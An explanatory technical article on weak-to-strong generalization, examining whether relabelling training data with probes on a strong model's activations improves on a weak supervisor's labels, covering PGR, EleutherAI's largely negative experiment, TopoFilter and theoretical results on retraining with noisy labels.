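# Training a model on a probe's labels instead of a weak supervisor's

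## Weak labels, probes and the idea of relabelling

Machine-learning models usually learn a task from labelled examples, and the labels are rarely all correct. In weak-to-strong training, the labels come from a source less capable than the model being trained, such as a small model or a person judging work beyond their competence. One proposed remedy is relabelling, which fits a small classifier to the strong model's internal activity, uses that classifier to give every training example a new label, and trains the strong model on the new labels instead of the old ones.

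SciQ is a collection of science questions. Researchers pair each question with a proposed answer, which a model has to mark right or wrong. In one example from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), the question is what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides in the air dissolve in rain, and the proposed answer is "acid snow" instead of the correct "acid rain". If a small language model marks that answer right, a much larger model trained on the small model's labels gets a false label for this item. It also trains on thousands of other labels, and how many of those are false depends on the small model. Lang and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Coin-flipping would mark 50% of test items correctly, and GPT-2 marked 64.7% correctly, so at that rate more than one label in three is false.

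The small model is the weak supervisor, its marks are weak labels, and the larger model is the student. The correct mark is the true label.

### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the experiment that later work has largely copied. Their concern was a future in which people must supervise models whose output they cannot check, such as a million lines of intricate code. They had no such model to study, so they let a small model stand in for the person. For a text-classification task the steps are these:

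1. Split a labelled dataset in half, keeping items that share a question on the same side. Finetune a small pretrained model (that is, continue its training) on the true labels of the first half. Its predictions on the second half are the weak labels.
2. Finetune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the student.
3. Finetune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels, as a ceiling.

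The experimenters then score all three models on separate test items whose true labels they know. Step 3 is used only for measurement, and it relies on information that nobody would have in the situation the experiment imitates.

In these tasks the weak labels are soft, meaning they give a probability for each class, such as 0.55 for "right" and 0.45 for "wrong". A hard label keeps only the chosen class, so predictions of 0.55 and 0.98 produce the same hard label and the difference in confidence is lost. For chess puzzles, where the task is to find the best move, Burns and colleagues used hard labels, each a single move from the weak model.

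### Measuring the result

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, expresses the student's improvement as a fraction of the distance between supervisor and ceiling:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In the SciQ experiment, the supervisor, GPT-2, scored 64.7%. The student, Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 77.9%. The same model trained on true labels scored 93.4%, which is the ceiling. The student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, so its PGR was about 0.46.

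PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, at 83.8%, the student reached 88.1%. The PGR was 0.45, almost the same as with GPT-2, for a gain of only 4.3 points. PGR is also sensitive to noise when the gap is narrow. If supervisor and ceiling are two points apart, one point of noise in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, a student trained with one variant of the loss scored 62.2% and its supervisor 64.9%, for a PGR of −0.11.

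Burns and colleagues found positive PGRs in almost every setting they tested, using models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 text-classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a PGR of 0.23 for two human researchers on a chat dataset and 0.97 for a group of Claude agents that continued work on the problem, but according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results disappeared in production. A PGR is measured on one dataset with one pair of models, and it may not hold for others.

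PGR can be computed from accuracies or AUCs. AUC (the area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Say three right answers get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong answers get 0.45 and 0.2. Five of the six right–wrong pairs are in the correct order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the ordering, so a classifier whose scores are all too high can lose accuracy without lowering its AUC. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that has tested relabelling directly, computes PGR from AUC, while Burns and colleagues and Lang and colleagues use accuracy on their classification tasks. EleutherAI's PGRs are therefore not directly comparable with those of the other two groups.

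### Activations and the two probes

Each layer of a neural network turns the vectors of numbers it receives into new vectors, called activations. A language model has one activation vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from one of these vectors, while the network stays fixed.

Probes therefore take little data and compute to train. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) fitted theirs to at most 500 labelled pairs in under a minute on one graphics processor. They used the last token's activations from layers around the middle of the network. EleutherAI used layer 16 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that middle layers worked slightly better than early or late ones.

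Two kinds of probe matter for relabelling. A k-nearest-neighbours probe stores the activations and labels of its training examples. To label a new item, it finds the k stored examples with the closest activations and takes a vote among their labels. EleutherAI set k to 50. If 35 of the 50 neighbours are labelled "right", the soft prediction is 0.7 and the hard prediction is "right". The majority will outvote a stray false label, but the probe will repeat a mistake that most of the neighbours share.

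Logistic regression learns one weight for each number in the activation vector. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w the weights and b a constant offset. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting means choosing w and b to make the training labels probable, subject to a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights.

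The penalty biases the probe towards large patterns in the activations. If one direction varies by 5 units from example to example and another by only 0.1, the probe needs a weight of 0.2 on the wide direction or 10 on the narrow one to move the weighted sum by 1. Because the weights are squared, the penalty is 2,500 times as large for the narrow direction. A heavily penalised probe will therefore rely mainly on the wide direction if that direction can fit the labels. Nearest-neighbour methods have a similar bias, because wide directions contribute most to the distances between examples.

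### The salience hypothesis

A property of the input is salient to a model when it accounts for much of the variation in the activations, which makes it easy to read from them. Burns and colleagues use salience to explain why a student might outdo its supervisor. They suggest that a large pretrained model should already represent whether a science answer is right, so the weak labels only have to point to that distinction. The supervisor's mistakes come from its own limitations and may not correspond to anything prominent in the student's activations. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version of this explanation, the weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's crude rules than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

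Relabelling tries to use that advantage. Finetuning can change the whole network, and with enough training the student starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that some students improved for a while and then got worse. On the text tasks, stopping each student at its best point gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, though finding that point requires true labels. A penalised probe is much less able to fit odd mistakes. If "this answer is right" is salient and "GPT-2 misjudges this item" is not, a probe fitted to the weak labels should pick up mostly the truth, and its predictions should be more accurate than those labels. The acid snow item would be close to other wrong answers, most of them correctly labelled, so the probe would label it "wrong" and the student would train on that label. EleutherAI tested this directly, with mostly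 negative results. The method may also be circular when the probe reads the same model that will train on its labels.

Some evidence fits the hypothesis. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. When Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's verdict trivially easy to read by adding it to every prompt, average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. A probe can likewise learn a pattern of mistakes if the activations contain one, so systematic errors, which recur on inputs of one kind, are more worrying than random errors, which are independent of the input.

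On a subset of the text tasks, a linear probe fitted to true labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for finetuning on true labels. So a linear probe could not recover everything the model was able to do, at least from the final layer, the only one examined. When the model was first finetuned on weak labels and the probe was then fitted to true ones, the probe reached 78%, which suggests that even flawed training can make the right answer easier to read.

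Some items may be too hard for the strong model. Lang and colleagues trained Qwen-14B to estimate the probability that it can answer an item correctly. The estimate was 13.4% for the acid snow item and 99.6% for an easy item about cancer. On items as hard as the acid snow one, a probe's label may be no better than GPT-2's guess.

Burns and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about the case they care about most, in which humans supervise future models. Models trained on large amounts of human text will probably represent human judgement, including its errors, very saliently, so a human supervisor's mistakes could be as easy to read from the model as the truth.

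One reason to fit a probe instead of just asking the strong model is that, with small models, asking can fail where a probe succeeds. Galatolo and Beloucif asked Qwen 3 0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, to pick the better of two chatbot replies from a dataset called Nectar. Its choices matched the dataset's labels 49.8% of the time, no better than chance, while a linear probe fitted to its activations with 500 labels matched them 75.3% of the time. But Qwen 3 14B reached 89.9% when asked directly, so this argument for probes looks weaker for larger models, at least on that dataset.

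Training one model on another's predictions is a much older idea. In self-training, a teacher model learns from labelled examples and predicts labels, called pseudo-labels, for unlabelled ones. A student model then learns from both sets. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) applied this method to 300 million unlabelled images in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. They used students at least as large as the teacher, added noise to the students' training, and used each student as the next teacher. The final model reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. However, their first teacher learned from true labels, whereas a probe in the relabelling setup is fitted to weak ones.

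### What a probe can learn from

A probe fitted to the weak labels needs no information that the student wouldn't have had anyway, so any advantage has to come from the strong model's activations. For example, Burns and colleagues took labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier that is right on 56.6% of ImageNet images, and fitted a linear probe to them using the activations of DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels. The probe was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% for a probe fitted to the true labels, which makes the PGR 0.42. However, the supervisor's mistakes may also be salient in the activations, in which case the probe learns them along with the task.

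Fitting the probe to true labels from other data, such as a small set checked by experts or a related task with known answers, keeps the weak supervisor's mistakes out of the fitting. However, a pattern that marks right answers in one set of examples may not mark them in another. In Galatolo and Beloucif's method, a current example of this approach, people supply up to 500 preference judgements to fit the probe, which then labels some 50,000 further pairs for training. The probe takes the place of a separate weak supervisor.

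One can also fit a probe without labels, by searching the activations for a direction that obeys a rule the truth must obey, such as giving a statement and its negation opposite verdicts. A supervisor's errors can't enter this way. But nothing in the search specifies the task either, and salient properties other than truth may also satisfy the rule.

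## The relabelling procedure and its direct test

Relabelling starts from a set of weak labels and a pretrained student, and it uses no true labels at any point. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a weak label for every training example.
2. Run the examples through the pretrained student and record one activation vector for each, taken from a single layer.
3. Fit a probe that predicts the weak labels from the activation vectors.
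4. Use the probe to predict a label for each of the same examples. These predictions are the probe labels.
5. Finetune a fresh copy of the pretrained student on the probe labels.

Step 5 uses most of the compute, but ordinary weak-to-strong training needs that step anyway. The copy in step 5 has to be fresh because a student already trained on the weak labels would start with some of the supervisor's mistakes.

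### Choices at each step

For step 2, the experimenter picks a layer and a token, usually starting with a layer near the middle. The last token is the usual choice because a language model processes text from left to right, so only that token's activations can depend on the whole question and answer.

The number of neighbours k, or the size of the penalty in logistic regression, controls how closely the probe in step 3 follows the weak labels. If k is 1, each training example is its own nearest neighbour and gets its weak label back. If k is the size of the dataset, every example gets the same average label and the student has nothing to learn. Logistic regression has the same two extremes, at a penalty of zero and at a very large one. A penalty that works for one model may not suit another. If every activation were twice as large, weights half the size would have the same effect and the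 penalty would be a quarter as large, so the same setting, such as 0.01, constrains the probe less for a model with larger activations.

Both the labels used to train the probe and the labels it produces can be soft or hard. A heavily penalised probe might give every example a probability between 0.45 and 0.6. If the experimenter keeps these labels soft, the student learns to make predictions close to 0.5, though their order (and therefore the AUC) may still be good. Hardening the labels turns them into targets of 0 or 1, but it requires a cut-off. If the supervisor marks too many answers right, a cut-off of 0.5 may label nearly all of them "right". Cutting at the median avoids this when the two classes are about equally common.

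Step 4 has a less obvious problem, which is that the probe predicts labels for the examples it was fitted to.

### In-sample and out-of-fold predictions

An in-sample prediction is a prediction for an example in the fitting data. These predictions can reproduce the weak labels because a language model's activation vectors have so many dimensions.

Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a logistic probe has 4,096 weights and one offset to adjust. Requiring the probe to output a soft label y for one example puts one linear equation on those 4,097 unknowns:

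w·h + b = log(y / (1 − y))

If there are 4,097 examples or fewer, with no exact redundancy among their activations, some choice of weights satisfies all the equations, whatever the labels are. An unpenalised probe will then output every weak label exactly, including the false ones, and step 5 becomes ordinary weak-to-strong training. Hard labels are even easier to reproduce, since the probe only has to put each example on the side of a boundary that matches its label. By a classical counting result, a linear boundary can do this for half of all possible labellings of 8,194 points (twice the number of unknowns).

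With more examples the copying is partial. Linear regression gives an exact formula for it, which is a reasonable guide to logistic regression too. Let y be an example's weak label, and let r be the prediction for that example from a probe fitted to all the others. The in-sample prediction is

c·y + (1 − c)·r

where c is a number between 0 and 1 that statisticians call the leverage. To see why, suppose the example's label happened to equal r. Adding the example to the data would leave the probe unchanged, because the probe already predicts r there without error. Moving the label from r to y then moves the prediction by a fixed fraction of that distance, and c is the fraction.

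Without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of adjustable weights, so with 4,097 weights and 10,000 examples they average 0.41. A penalty lowers the total, mainly by reducing the contribution of directions in which the activations vary little. If λ is the penalty per example, a direction in which the activations have variance v counts as v / (v + λ) of a weight. With λ at 1, a direction with a standard deviation of 5 counts as 0.96 of a weight and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as 0.01, so thousands of low-variance directions can add very little. For a nearest-neighbours probe that includes each example among its own k neighbours, c is 1/k.

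Suppose GPT-2 labels the acid snow item "right" (y = 1), while the rest of the data points towards "wrong" (r = 0.2). The label that the student receives then depends on the probe:

| Probe | Weight on the item's own weak label | Probe label |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no penalty, 4,097 examples or fewer | 1 | 1.00 |
| Linear, no penalty, 10,000 examples | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Linear, penalised to the equivalent of 300 weights, 10,000 examples | 0.03 | 0.22 |
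| Nearest neighbours, k = 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 50 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

In the second row, the other examples favour the correct mark, but the item's own false label still pushes the result above 0.5.

Out-of-fold prediction removes each example's own label from the calculation. The experimenter splits the examples into, say, five folds, fits a probe to four of them, predicts labels for the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has its predictions. Each example then gets a label close to r from a probe fitted without it. This takes five probe fits instead of one, each on 80% of the data. With nearest neighbours, the experimenter can simply leave each example out of its own vote.

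Related examples, such as SciQ items that share a question, should go in the same fold because their activations will be similar. If the supervisor makes the same mistake on two of them, a probe fitted to one will repeat the mistake on the other. Out-of-fold prediction also fails to remove systematic errors, because the other folds contain the same kind of input with the same false labels.

Comparing the probe's labels with the weak labels is a quick way to check whether relabelling has changed much. GPT-2 mislabels about 35% of SciQ items, but a probe whose hard labels match 99% of GPT-2's labels can have corrected at most 1% of the items.

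### EleutherAI's experiment

EleutherAI tested the procedure directly and described the results in a blog post, *Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The post is undated, but the work is probably from 2024, because the student model is Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April of that year. Both models used in the test are now far behind the best available.

The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model from Alibaba with a sixteenth as many parameters as the student. EleutherAI used 25 text datasets, most of them from Burns and colleagues' experiments. On four of these (OpenBookQA and three datasets about ethical judgements), the supervisor, student and ceiling all had AUCs above 0.999, so EleutherAI reported only on the other 21.

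Each dataset had four parts. The supervisor trained on the true labels of one part and then produced soft labels for two others. The student trained on one of those, and the other was a validation set for deciding when to stop training. The fourth part, with true labels, was the test set. This stopping rule used no true labels, but it favoured the version of the student that best predicted the supervisor's labels.

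All models trained for three passes over their data with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Unless the post specifies otherwise, the students also trained with an extra loss term that rewards confident predictions. That term pulls the student towards its own current answers, which is partly what relabelling is meant to do. The experiment may therefore understate how much a probe would add to training without that term.

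Ordinary weak-to-strong training gave a positive PGR on all 21 datasets. EleutherAI compared this baseline with three uses of a probe. The nearest-neighbours probe (k = 50) and the logistic probe (penalty 0.01) both used activations from layer 16.

Direct prediction tests the probe without finetuning a student. EleutherAI fitted the probe to the weak labels of the student's training set and scored its predictions on the test set. The test examples were new to the probe, so copying the labels it was fitted to couldn't affect the score.

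For filtering, EleutherAI dropped the 10% of training examples on which the probe and the weak label disagreed most, then trained the student on the remaining weak labels. This leaves most of the false labels in place when the supervisor is poor. If 35 of 100 labels are false, then even if all ten dropped labels are false, 25 of the remaining 90 are still false, or 28%.

Relabelling followed the five steps above with in-sample predictions. The post doesn't mention excluding an example from its own vote, so each example was presumably one of its own 50 neighbours, and its own label had a weight of 2%. In the logistic version, that weight could have been much larger, depending on the number of examples and the spread of the activations.

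### TopoFilter

EleutherAI also filtered with TopoFilter, a method for finding wrongly labelled images that Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise*. The idea is that correctly labelled examples of a class form a dense cluster in the activations, while a falsely labelled example sits alone among examples of another class. The filter works as follows:

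1. Link every example to its k nearest neighbours.
2. For each class, remove the links to examples with other labels and keep only the largest group that is still connected.
3. Among the examples kept so far, drop any for which less than a fraction ζ of the k nearest neighbours share its label.

The procedure includes the last step because false labels are common around the edges of a cluster. Wu and colleagues proved that, given enough data, the filter very probably leaves a cleaner set and keeps most of the correctly labelled examples. The proof requires ζ to be larger than (1 + |τ₁₀ − τ₀₁|)/2, where τ₁₀ and τ₀₁ are the rates at which each class gets the other's label. If these rates are 30% and 10%, ζ has to be above 0.6.

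The proof also assumes that the chance of a false label depends only on the true class, not on the input, but a weak model's errors are often systematic. If GPT-2 accepts nearly every wrong answer that shares a word with the right one, such as "acid snow", those items may form a dense group with matching false labels, and the filter could keep them all.

Wu and colleagues also alternated filtering with training, so that the activations improved as the data became cleaner. They reported better results than earlier methods on three image datasets. EleutherAI used activations from the pretrained student and seems to have filtered only once, which makes its version a weaker test of the method. It set k to 50 for both the linking and the neighbour check, and adjusted ζ to make the filter drop 10% of the examples.

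On seven datasets, however, keeping only the largest connected group had already removed more than 10% of the examples. These examples could have had false labels, but a class could also split into separate groups by topic or wording, and the filter would then discard whole groups of correctly labelled examples.

### Results and parameter sweeps

All three uses of the probe did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training. They did poorly on many datasets, though they occasionally beat the ordinary student on others. If the probes had made no difference, they would have won on about half the datasets by chance, so winning only occasionally suggests that they did some harm.

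EleutherAI presented these results only as plots, one of which cuts off some extremely low PGRs. Without the underlying AUCs, it is hard to tell whether those low values came from bad probes or from narrow gaps between weak and strong performance. The post gives no significance tests for the probe methods.

EleutherAI varied the layer, k and the penalty to see whether better settings would help, and plotted the probe's AUC minus that of the weak labels. No combination was obviously better than the original one. Logistic regression did best with a penalty near 0.01, "when it works at all". With nearest neighbours, results improved gradually on a few datasets as k rose above 50, but got steadily worse on most.

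The decline with larger k is some evidence against the salience hypothesis. A larger k should make the probe rely more on whatever is prominent in the activations, so if the truth were the most prominent thing there, accuracy should have risen for a while on most datasets. But a large k also averages over examples that have little in common, which may explain some of the decline. No setting in the sweeps worked well, even though the settings were compared using true labels, which nobody would have in a real application.

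In-sample prediction probably didn't cause the poor results. Copying pulls the probe labels back towards the weak labels, so on its own it should bring the student's result closer to the ordinary one. The direct-prediction scores, which copying couldn't affect, were also poor. Those scores also roughly indicate how accurate out-of-fold labels would be. On a dataset where the probe's test AUC is below that of the weak labels, out-of-fold relabelling would on average make the labels worse.

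Burns and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result for probes. They fitted linear probes to weak labels, with early stopping but no penalty, and found about the same weak-to-strong improvement as with finetuning, although finetuning scored higher. But their weak supervisor in that experiment was a linear probe on a small frozen model. EleutherAI compared its probe with a supervisor whose whole network had been adapted to the task, which is harder to beat. The two findings are compatible, and EleutherAI's comparison is closer to how relabelling would be used.

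### Why the probes did poorly

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, the model could close the rest of the gap to the ceiling only by learning from true labels, not from reworked weak ones. EleutherAI's other interventions also failed, which fits this explanation. For example, relabelling the data with the finetuned student's own predictions gave no consistent improvement.

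But the results could also mean that a probe on one layer recovers the model's knowledge poorly. Burns and colleagues' comparison supports this reading, since a linear probe fitted to true labels scored ten points below finetuning. A probe that weak would do badly even if the student had plenty of unused knowledge. Burns and colleagues also found that stopping their students' training at the best moment raised PGR considerably, so ordinary training had left some knowledge unused in at least some of their models. EleutherAI's occasional wins, if they are more than chance, are also evidence against its explanation.

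Fitting the same probes to true labels would help separate the two explanations. If those probes also scored below the ordinary student, the poor results would provide little evidence about what information the student's activations still contained. If they scored well above the student, the activations contained the information and the probes trained on weak labels failed to find it. EleutherAI's post reports no such comparison.

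An inaccurate probe doesn't necessarily make relabelling fail, because a student can become more accurate than the labels it trains on, as it does in ordinary weak-to-strong training. However, a probe's labels could be worse to train on than weak labels with the same accuracy. The probe's mistakes are by construction a simple function of the student's activations, which should make them easy for the student to learn. The weak supervisor's mistakes may be more like noise for the student, and so harder to learn.

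EleutherAI tested one pair of models, and the student was small for 2024. EleutherAI warned that the negative results might not hold for larger models, since Burns and colleagues had found that the confidence term helped much more at larger scales. The experiment is fairly good evidence that fitting an off-the-shelf probe to weak labels doesn't reliably improve an 8-billion-parameter student on text classification. It is much weaker evidence about a model hundreds of times larger, whose activations may separate right answers from wrong ones more cleanly.

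### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of EleutherAI's relabelling experiment, with the same models or larger ones. The closest later work differs from it in too many ways to show whether the result replicates.

Lang and colleagues smooth the weak labels over a graph, which is similar to a vote among neighbours, and report better students than plain finetuning produces. In one of their experiments the supervisor was Qwen-1.8B and the student Qwen-14B. However, their full method also estimates which items the student can answer on its own, so its overall gain can't be attributed to smoothing alone. On one of their datasets, changing the loss function but not the labels raised accuracy from 80.9% to 83.3% and PGR from 0.18 to 0.40. A test of relabelling would need to hold the loss fixed to avoid crediting the probe with such a gain.

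Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a more successful use of probes to edit training data. A chatbot had become more willing to give harmful answers after training on pairs of replies, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. The researchers used a probe to rank the pairs, then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected replies, and repeated the training. Both edits reduced harmful answers more when the pairs were ranked by the probe than when they were ranked using gradients or another language model's judgement. This probe had to find the examples behind one known behaviour, whereas a probe used for relabelling has to get the whole task right from labels that are often wrong.

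In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study the broader family of methods that improve weak labels before training on them. They ask whether other approaches could do better under the usual probabilistic assumptions, including approaches that would need too much computation to be practical. Their analysis concerns what label refinement can achieve in principle, so it can't show whether EleutherAI's probes failed because of the method or because of the models.

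## When a probe is more accurate than the labels it was fitted to

A probe may still be more accurate than the labels it was fitted to, despite EleutherAI's poor results. Fitting a probe averages over many weak labels, which tends to remove random mistakes and keep systematic ones.

### Votes among neighbours

Take a nearest-neighbours probe that labels each item by a vote of its five nearest neighbours, leaving out the item's own label. Suppose each weak label has a 30% chance of being false, independently of the others, and all the neighbours share the item's true class. The vote goes wrong if three or more of the five labels are false, which has a probability of

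10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

The probe labels are then wrong on 16.3% of items, compared with 30% for the weak labels.

In practice, some neighbours belong to the other class. If each neighbour shares the item's class with probability 0.9, its vote is wrong when it shares the class but has a false label (0.9 × 0.3), or when it belongs to the other class and has a correct label (0.1 × 0.7). That makes 34% of votes wrong, and the majority vote of five is wrong 22.0% of the time. If neighbours share the class with probability 0.77, the majority vote is wrong 30.4% of the time, slightly more often than the weak labels.

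In general, if neighbours share the class with probability s and labels are false with probability p, the chance of a misleading vote is

½ − ½(2s − 1)(1 − 2p)

The factor 1 − 2p, where p is the fraction of labels that are false, measures how much signal is left in a label. It is 1 when all the labels are correct, 0.4 when 30% are false, and 0 when the labels are random.

Now suppose 30% of the labels are still false, but most of the mistakes are systematic. The supervisor is always wrong in one region of the activations, which contains 20% of the items, and wrong at random on 12.5% of the rest (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). If an item's neighbours always share its class and lie on the same side of the region's border, a vote of five is wrong on every item inside the region and 1.6% of those outside, which is 21.3% of all items. A larger vote can remove the random mistakes, but the error never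 falls below 20%.

| Mistakes in the weak labels (30% in each case) | Error, vote of 5 | Error, vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, neighbours always share the class | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Random, neighbours share the class with probability 0.9 | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Always wrong on 20% of items, random on the rest | 21.3% | 20.0% |

The table flatters large votes, because real neighbours get further away as k grows and are less likely to share the item's class.

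### The retraining theorem

Linear probes also average over labels. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, analysed a simple case mathematically. They fit a linear classifier to noisy labels, use it to predict a hard label for each training example, and fit a second linear classifier to those predictions. The first classifier serves as the probe and the second as the student.

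In their data model, an example of class y (+1 or −1) has the feature vector

x = y(1 + u)μ + z

The vector μ points from one class towards the other. The random number u is positive, so every example is at least γ, the length of μ, from the boundary between the classes. The space has d dimensions, and the term z is Gaussian noise in the directions perpendicular to μ. Each given label ŷ is wrong with probability p, independently of everything else.

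The classifier is an average of the n training vectors, each multiplied by its given label:

θ = (1/n) Σ ŷᵢxᵢ

The probe predicts +1 for a new x if x·θ is positive and −1 otherwise. Each correct label adds a step along μ to the average, and each false one subtracts a step, so if a fraction p of the labels are false, 1 − 2p of the signal remains on average. The noise z cancels out as n grows, whether or not the labels are correct. Random false labels therefore weaken the signal without changing its direction, and more examples can make up for the loss.

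Das and colleagues prove that the classifier is more accurate than its labels if

n ≥ 8λ² · log(1/p) · d / ((1 − 2p)²γ⁴)

where λ is the largest variance of z in any direction (the result also excludes some extremely low values of p). Going from 30% to 40% false labels roughly triples the required number of examples, while doubling the separation γ divides it by 16. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For the 50-dimensional example below, it asks for about 37,000 training examples, but 300 were enough in the simulation.

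Whether a second round of training helps is a separate question, and the paper's main result addresses it. Let

N = λ²d / (γ⁴(1 − 2p)²)

For large n and d, retraining improves accuracy if p is close enough to ½, z has a similar variance in all directions, and n is between about N log N and dN. These limits hold only up to unspecified constant factors, so they don't give a number of examples for a particular probe. The lower limit exists because, with too few examples, the predicted labels would be no more accurate than the given ones. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit may come only from their method of proof.

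Retraining helps more when the labels are noisier. The error bounds shrink exponentially as n grows, at a rate proportional to (1 − 2p)² for the original classifier and about 1 − 2p for the retrained one. These factors are 0.16 and 0.4 when 30% of the labels are false, and 0.01 and 0.1 when 45% are. A larger separation also helps, because it lowers N and therefore the number of examples needed.

Separation matters because the classifier corrects false labels mainly on examples far from the boundary. Near the boundary, the leftover noise in θ can determine the prediction, so the new mistakes are no longer independent of the input. Each predicted label also depends on the whole training set, including the example's own given label. This dependence made the proof difficult, but accounting for it means the theorem covers in-sample predictions, the kind EleutherAI used.

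The paper's illustration uses 50 dimensions and 300 training examples, with 40% of the labels false. With γ² = 0.5, the original classifier is right on 89% of test examples and the retrained one on 97.67%. With γ² = 0.3, both are right on 68%. The labels are 60% correct, so a probe can be more accurate than its labels even when retraining doesn't improve it further. The exact figures depend on the simulated data, because with so few examples the strength of the signal in θ varies by about 30% from one sample to the next.

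### Retraining on real images

Das and colleagues also tested retraining on real images whose labels they had randomised, a technique for keeping individual labels private. In one test, they fitted a linear probe on a frozen image network to DomainNet, a dataset with 345 classes. Retraining on all the predicted labels raised accuracy from 23.6% to 29.2% at the higher of two noise levels and from 48.3% to 52.1% at the lower one. Retraining only on examples whose given and predicted labels agreed raised it further. When the original training included a correction for the noise, retraining on all the predicted labels at the lower noise level raised accuracy only from 58.5% to 58.6%. This fits EleutherAI's suggestion that relabelling may add little beyond what ordinary training achieves.

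In another test, Das and colleagues trained whole networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. At the highest noise level on CIFAR-10, 32.6% of the given labels were correct, compared with 59.3% of the predicted ones. At the lowest noise level on CIFAR-100, 68.1% of the given labels were correct, compared with 66.5% of the predicted ones, but retraining still raised test accuracy from 55.8% to 57.0%. So the more accurate set of labels isn't always the better one to train on. These experiments used a validation set with true labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training, though the paper reports that retraining also helps without one.

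### Where weak labels break the assumptions

Das and colleagues limit their theory to uniform noise, in which every example has the same chance of a false label. Like the proof behind TopoFilter, the theory therefore leaves out systematic errors. A weak supervisor's labels don't fit uniform noise well. If the supervisor repeats a mistake on similar items, averaging more of its labels can strengthen the mistake instead of cancelling it.

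The model also assumes that a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly. Burns and colleagues' probes were far from perfectly accurate on their text tasks, even when fitted to true labels. The condition on variances is doubtful too, since a language model's activations can vary far more in some directions than in others.

### Correct labels near false ones

Probes can still correct some systematic mistakes. In the voting example, every neighbour of an item in the bad region was also in the region. If the region were so small or thin that most neighbours were outside it, their correct labels could win the vote.

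Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a theorem. (A different Lang ran the SciQ experiments.) They treat weak labels as a deterministic function of the input and consider each class separately. The analyst can define neighbours by any symmetric relation, such as having similar activations or being paraphrases of each other.

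The theorem assumes that the student is robust, meaning that it gives neighbours the same label. It also assumes expansion, which means that if a set of correctly labelled items that the student gets right makes up a large enough share g of all correctly labelled items, the set's neighbours include more than a share c·g of the falsely labelled items. If the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled items and c is 0.9, a robust student must also be right on at least 81% of the falsely labelled ones.

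If a share α of the weak labels is false and the student is robust everywhere, the bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

The bound has another term for items on which the student isn't robust. If α is 0.3, c is 0.9, and the student disagrees with 30% of the weak labels, its error is at most 0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 1.35), or 19.5%. At the same rate of disagreement, the bound is lower than the supervisor's error only if c is above two-thirds. In the voting example, only a third of the false labels have correctly labelled neighbours, so c can't exceed one-third and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

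Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan tested their theory on film reviews. Their weak supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise left it unlabeled. The student was a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained text encoder, so it was in effect a probe. The researchers estimated c by rewriting reviews with language models and checking how the classifier's correct predictions carried over to the rewritten reviews.

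| True class | Estimated c | Rule's error | Bound on probe's error | Probe's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The last column shows the worst of five training runs. The probe corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made slightly more mistakes than the rule on positive ones. The theory predicted which class would improve, but this is one small experiment. The search for the lowest c was heuristic and could have missed a lower value.

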